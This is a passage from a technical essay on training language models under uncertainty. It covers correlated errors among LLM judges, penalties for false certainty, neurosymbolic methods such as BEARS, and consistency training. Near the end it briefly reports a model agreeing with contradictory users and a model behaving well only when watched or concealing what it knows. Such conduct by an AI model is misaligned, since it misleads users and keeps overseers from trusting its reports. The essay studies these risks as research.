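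Kohli's nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on sentences where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

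Agreement between models is more informative on some subjects than on others. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve the same problems. When all four gave the same answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on a set of competition-style mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions. The models' wrong answers to the mathematics problems usually differed. On the science questions, the models sometimes made the same mistake, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit when the question required another.

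Repeated samples from one model are even less independent, which weakens the case for majority-vote rewards. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from the same model, compared with 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine wrong answers that a DeepSeek model gave to trivia questions. For four of them, all three further samples supported the wrong answer.

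Reasoning before answering makes a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. On difficult science questions, two wrong sampled answers from the smaller model matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. This rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons across the two models and five benchmarks. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so voting among samples didn't become less useful overall.

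### What shared errors do to the estimates

A moderate amount of sharing is enough to mislead the calculation. Take the three sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 again, but suppose that the second and third are both wrong on 12% of questions instead of the 6% expected by chance. Their errors now have a correlation of 0.33, which is lower than Kohli's average. The correlation between their answers rises from 0.24 to 0.48, and the other two correlations don't change. The formula then gives these accuracies:

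| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.78 |

The best source now ties for last place, because the other two appear to confirm each other. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) reports that a related method can cope with a "cartel", a biased subgroup of sources that has corrupted the data. Panels of language-model judges are a harder case, since Kohli found that removing any one judge hardly changed the panel's independence. The Dawid–Skene method lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% and 96%.

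If all the sources draw on the same belief, the correlations may not reveal it. Suppose that three sources learned from one textbook and independently repeat its answers 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, giving the opposite answer otherwise. Their correlations are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the calculation returns accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these are rates of agreement with the textbook. If the textbook is right about 80% of the questions, the true accuracies are 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62. More questions would only make the wrong estimates more precise, and more sources of this kind would bring the majority's answers closer to the textbook's.

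On questions where the textbook is wrong 80% of the time, the same sources have accuracies of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.38. All three are worse than chance, so the assumption that most sources beat chance is false there, even if it holds on every question people have been able to check. The correlations are the same as they would be if the textbook were right.

At least one model may still be right when the majority is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model did better than the majority, at 90.5%, but identifying it required an answer key.

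Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, called anchors, to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share.

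## Keeping several worlds open instead of choosing one

If neither anchors nor independent sources can settle which world is true, a model can report that several remain possible. A confidence reward penalises this report, but it is the most accurate one on average for a calibrated model.

### What false certainty costs

As shown earlier, a calibrated model that reports a credence of p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p). If it reports 1 instead, its penalty is 1 whenever the event doesn't happen, so its expected penalty rises to 1 − p, which is 1/p times as high.

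| Calibrated credence p | Expected penalty for reporting p | Expected penalty for reporting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

False certainty adds little to the expected penalty when the model was already nearly certain. It adds the most when two answers are equally likely, where picking one at random and treating it as certain doubles the penalty.

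The logarithmic score is harsher, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. Even assigning 0.99 to one side of a tie brings an average penalty of 3.33 bits, compared with 1 bit for reporting 0.5.

The same calculation works for whole worlds. If the railway credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.38 are calibrated, their expected Brier penalty is 0.686. Committing to a world adds its squared distance from those credences, which brings the total to 1.32 for "both true" and 1.28 for "B only". Either choice nearly doubles the penalty, and "both true" has the higher penalty of the two even though it is the most probable world.

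Certainty also prevents learning from later evidence in the usual way. Updating multiplies each world's weight by how probable the evidence is in that world, so a weight of zero stays at zero.

Reporting 1 can be an improvement if the model is underconfident. When the model would otherwise report 0.7, reporting 1 lowers the expected Brier penalty only if such events happen more than 85% of the time, because the true frequency is then closer to 1 than to 0.7. Checking how often they happen requires data on outcomes.

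### When a decision needs a single answer

Someone can choose one action while still considering several worlds possible. Suppose the railway company must decide now whether to hire drivers. Hiring them wastes £1 million if the line doesn't open this year, and not hiring them costs £3 million if it does. With a credence of 0.35 that the line will open, the expected cost is £0.65 million for hiring and £1.05 million for not hiring. The company should hire, although the line probably won't open. If a model had rounded 0.35 down to 0, the company would have wrongly decided not to hire.

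Some tasks need a single answer, such as an exam question that gives a mark only for the right option. The model should then give the most likely answer, but it can still keep its credence for other uses. When several teams need plans that fit together, they should all plan for the same complete world, because rounding each credence to true or false separately can produce an impossible combination.

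### Why independent credences force a choice

Keeping several worlds open takes more than a list of credences. Suppose exactly one of two propositions is true, and a network gives them credences a and b. If it treats them as independent, the probability that it breaks the rule is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Neither product can be negative, so the probability is zero only if both products are zero. This leaves two solutions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network with independent credences must therefore become certain in order to satisfy the rule, even if nothing favours either solution. A network that gives a probability to each combination has no such problem:

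| Belief | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Probability that the rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Independent, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 82% |
| Joint, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The top and bottom rows have the same two credences. They differ only in the correlation between the propositions, which the independent network can't represent.

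In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, with labels that recorded only whether the digits differed. The network's credences about the two digits were independent. In all 20 runs it learned to predict the label, but in 11 it classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

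They also prove that such a network can keep several readings open only if the rules fix some concepts and allow every combination of the others. A rule that fixed the first digit and left the second unconstrained would meet this condition, but useful rules rarely do.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* reported that independent networks didn't become overconfident on the traffic-light task when training included examples that broke the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that those examples remove the ambiguity the network was supposed to preserve. The rule is broken only when both lights are on, so the network learns from these examples what a lit light looks like.

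The reply is convincing, but removing the independence assumption isn't enough to keep several worlds open. *Independence Is Not an Issue* also describes a "winner-take-all" theorem about networks that assign a probability to each combination. If two combinations are equally acceptable, each training step increases the lead of whichever is already more probable. The proof covers a network with one layer, and experiments show the same effect in deeper ones.

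### Training for a spread of solutions

Van Krieken and colleagues therefore changed the training target as well. Instead of rewarding any combination that gives the correct label, they trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all such combinations. They measured calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Network | Training target | Label accuracy | Calibration error for digits |
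|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Correct label | 99.8% | 55.0% |
| Independent | Even spread | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| Joint | Correct label | 99.7% | 45.0% |
| Joint | Even spread | 99.7% | 6.6% |

Only the joint network with the even target predicted the labels while remaining properly uncertain about the digits. With that target, the independent network failed to learn to predict the labels.

An even target can also keep a question open when the data would have settled it. On a version of the traffic-light task, a network that predicts one digit and then the other read 99.9% of the digits correctly with the ordinary target and 88.8% with the even one.

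*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) presents BEARS, a method that trains an ensemble of networks one after another. It rewards each network for predicting the labels, for reading the concepts differently from the ensemble's average, and for being uncertain. The final credences are the average over all the networks. In effect, BEARS reverses the confidence reward by favoring the greatest uncertainty about the concepts among networks that predict the labels well. Having to predict the labels stops the networks from being uncertain about everything.

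On sums of the digits 0 to 4, where the training examples do not determine how to read several of the digits, BEARS reduced the calibration error for digits from 69% to 37%. An ordinary ensemble, whose members are not rewarded for disagreeing about the digits, reduced it only to 64%. On driving scenes, BEARS reduced the error from 84% to 58%, compared with 79% for the ordinary ensemble. The original network's calibration error for the *sums* was only 2%, so its confidence in the sums did not show that it was misreading digits.

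A single network can also learn the joint distribution. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that starts with every concept hidden and fills them in gradually, taking into account those already filled in. On the same sums, its calibration error was 4.6% when training rewarded uncertainty only among readings that gave the correct sum, and 37.9%, no better than BEARS, when training rewarded uncertainty among all readings. On driving scenes, BEARS was slightly better calibrated. The choice of possibilities to keep open seems to matter at least as much as the type of network.

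If the rules treat some values as interchangeable, no special training is necessary. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* takes an ordinary trained network and averages its credences over every relabelling that leaves the output unchanged. In one test, the network saw digits from 0 to 5, but the training labels revealed only whether each digit was 0, one of {1, 2} or one of {3, 4, 5}. Every method below predicted these labels with at least 99% accuracy:

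| Method | Calibration error on the ambiguous digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 58.8% |
| BEARS, five networks | 10.2% |
| Even target | 5.4% |
| Diffusion, same training time | 4.9% |
| Diffusion, ten times the training | 2.1% |
| Averaging over relabellings | 1.3% |

Averaging and the even target had an advantage in this comparison because they used the list of interchangeable digits directly, while BEARS and the diffusion model had to learn the ambiguity during training.

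*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains that these methods help users see which concepts to distrust. None of them reduces the number of solutions that fit the rules.

An even spread isn't entirely neutral either, because it depends on how the worlds are divided. Equal weights on the four railway worlds give a credence of 1/2 that the line costs more than planned. If someone divides "more than planned" into "slightly more" and "far more", there are six worlds, and equal weights give 2/3 without any new evidence. An even spread does at least give every world some weight, so later evidence can correct it.

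### Telling justified uncertainty from hedging

A network that has learned nothing can look about as well calibrated as one that has found a real tie between possible worlds. The homotopy paper shows this with pairs of digits labelled by whether exactly one is odd. A network with independent credences and an even target gave each digit a 0.5 credence of being odd. Its calibration error was 1.6%, compared with 1.3% for the averaging method, and both were as uncertain as possible about each digit. But the first network predicted the labels no better than chance, while the averaging method predicted 97% of them correctly.

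Without those outside labels, one can look at the **correlations between answers**. Suppose exactly one of two statements must be true, and a model gives each a probability of 0.5. If it has narrowed the possibilities to two worlds, it gives "exactly one is true" a probability of 1, whereas a model that answers 0.5 to everything gives that 0.5 too. When asked both questions together many times, the first model always marks exactly one statement as true, while a model that picks each answer independently does so only half the time.

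This test catches careless hedging, but a model can pass it by giving equal weight to every logically possible world. A further test could check whether the model links claims in ways that logic doesn't require, such as claims about a railway's delays and its costs. But a model can invent such links, and it can still conceal an answer it knows, so its responses alone can't prove that its uncertainty reflects everything it knows.

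Another sign of ambiguity is disagreement between runs that start differently. When some runs read the digits correctly and others reverse them, with equally good results, the ambiguity is real. But runs can also agree by chance because of where they started. In the homotopy paper's experiment, the averaged credences of one group of ten networks had a calibration error of 58.9%. Another group's error was 0.5%, because its networks happened to split evenly between the two readings.

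The measure exaggerates this difference. If six of ten networks reverse the readings, the average still gives the correct reading a credence of about 0.4. But the answer with the higher credence is then wrong on nearly every digit, so the calibration error is close to 60%.

Runs of a language model usually share a pretrained starting point, so they may agree for that reason alone. Starting each run from different initial answers would help. Bootstrapping samples predictable sets of answers, so many runs could then reveal several such sets, whereas a search for the most predictable set would return only one. How often each set appears would still measure how predictable it is, not how likely it is to be true.

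A more practical test is whether the uncertainty shows **which anchor would split the candidates best**. If the worlds determine the answer to a question, that answer provides the most information on average when the credence in "yes" is closest to 0.5. With the railway weights of 0.38, 0.32, 0.22 and 0.08, the expected gains are:

| Question | Credence in "yes" | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
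| Does exactly one of A and B happen? | 0.54 | 0.995 bits |
| Does the line open this year (A)? | 0.60 | 0.971 bits |
| Do both A and B happen? | 0.38 | 0.958 bits |
| Does it cost more than planned (B)? | 0.70 | 0.881 bits |

A model that gives 0.5 to everything offers no guidance on what to label next. Marconato and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty could provide that guidance, using images of coloured shapes. They gave a network ten labelled examples of red squares, then used its uncertainty to choose which objects to label next. With BEARS, the network identified over 90% of the concepts correctly after 50 more labels. Without BEARS, its uncertainty was no more useful than choosing at random, and accuracy levelled off at around 75%. The test needs some labels, but it checks whether the uncertainty is informative as those labels reduce it.

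### Training language models to be self-consistent

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, propose using consistency much more broadly in training. They argue that many failures of language models cannot be seen in any single answer. In their example, one user suggests that the flavour enhancer MSG is harmful and another that it is safe, and the model agrees with both. Each user may be pleased, but the two answers contradict each other.

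One proposal is to give each group of answers a score of 0 if it is consistent and −1 if it is not. Developers could discard inconsistent answers, add the score to an ordinary training objective, or find the consistent distribution closest to the model's current one and train the model towards it. The last option resembles replacing incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones.

Pres and colleagues foresee that a model could satisfy such a score by becoming "overly conservative" and saying too little to contradict itself. They suggest either combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or applying consistency training after the ordinary training, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

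In an appendix, Pres and colleagues write that self-consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, since a model might achieve it through a "coherent yet unfaithful or unsafe policy", such as appearing well behaved whenever people are watching. They don't think this defeats their proposal, because they expect models that describe their own behaviour reliably to be easier to oversee, and think such a model might even report an intention to deceive.

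They therefore recognise that consistent *behaviour* can be bad, but they don't discuss the corresponding problem for facts, which is that several sets of answers can be equally consistent. A model that always says MSG is safe and one that always says it is harmful both get a perfect score.

The score can also push a model towards one of these sets without any explicit reward for confidence. The reason is the independence problem again, because a model answers different users in separate conversations. Suppose it says yes to "Is MSG safe?" 80% of the time and yes to "Is MSG harmful?" 60% of the time. The two answers are consistent only if exactly one is yes:

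- "Safe" and "not harmful" come up together 32% of the time.
- "Not safe" and "harmful" come up together 12% of the time.

If developers discard the other pairs, the model says that MSG is safe in 73% of those left. Suppose they train the model to match these proportions and repeat the process. The model still answers each question separately, so each further round squares the odds, like the power rule with β = 2. The share of remaining pairs in which it says MSG is safe rises to 88%, then 98%, then over 99.9%. If the first two figures had been 60% and 80%, the same procedure would have made the model certain that MSG is harmful.

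Pres and colleagues note that most existing work does only one round, but they suggest repeating it. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model would stop the process before the model becomes certain, but some contradictions would remain. The model could avoid both problems by stating probabilities, such as 73% for "safe" and 27% for "harmful", which it could repeat in every conversation without contradicting itself. However, it could do the same with 50% for each, so hedging becomes possible again.

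The remedies therefore do different jobs:

| Remedy | Effect on hedging | What decides between worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding helpful, specific answers | Discourages it, even when the uncertainty is justified | The raters' beliefs |
| Staying close to the pretrained model | Prevents new hedging but keeps any that was there | The model's prior |
| BEARS, even targets and joint models | Limit uncertainty to what the rules and labels leave open | Nothing, so the tie remains |
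| Scoring credences against real outcomes | Penalises it when the model could have known more | The outcomes |

Both of Pres and colleagues' remedies are reasonable protections against empty answers, but neither gives a reason to expect the remaining answers to be true unless the raters or the pretrained model already favour the truth. In their appendix, they advise using human feedback sparingly and not treating it as a gold standard.

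A model can't supply the information needed to calibrate it, because someone has to check its answers against an external source. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tried this with forecasts of real events. Training on the Brier score improved the model's calibration and its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Training it to imitate example answers improved that ability less and made calibration worse.
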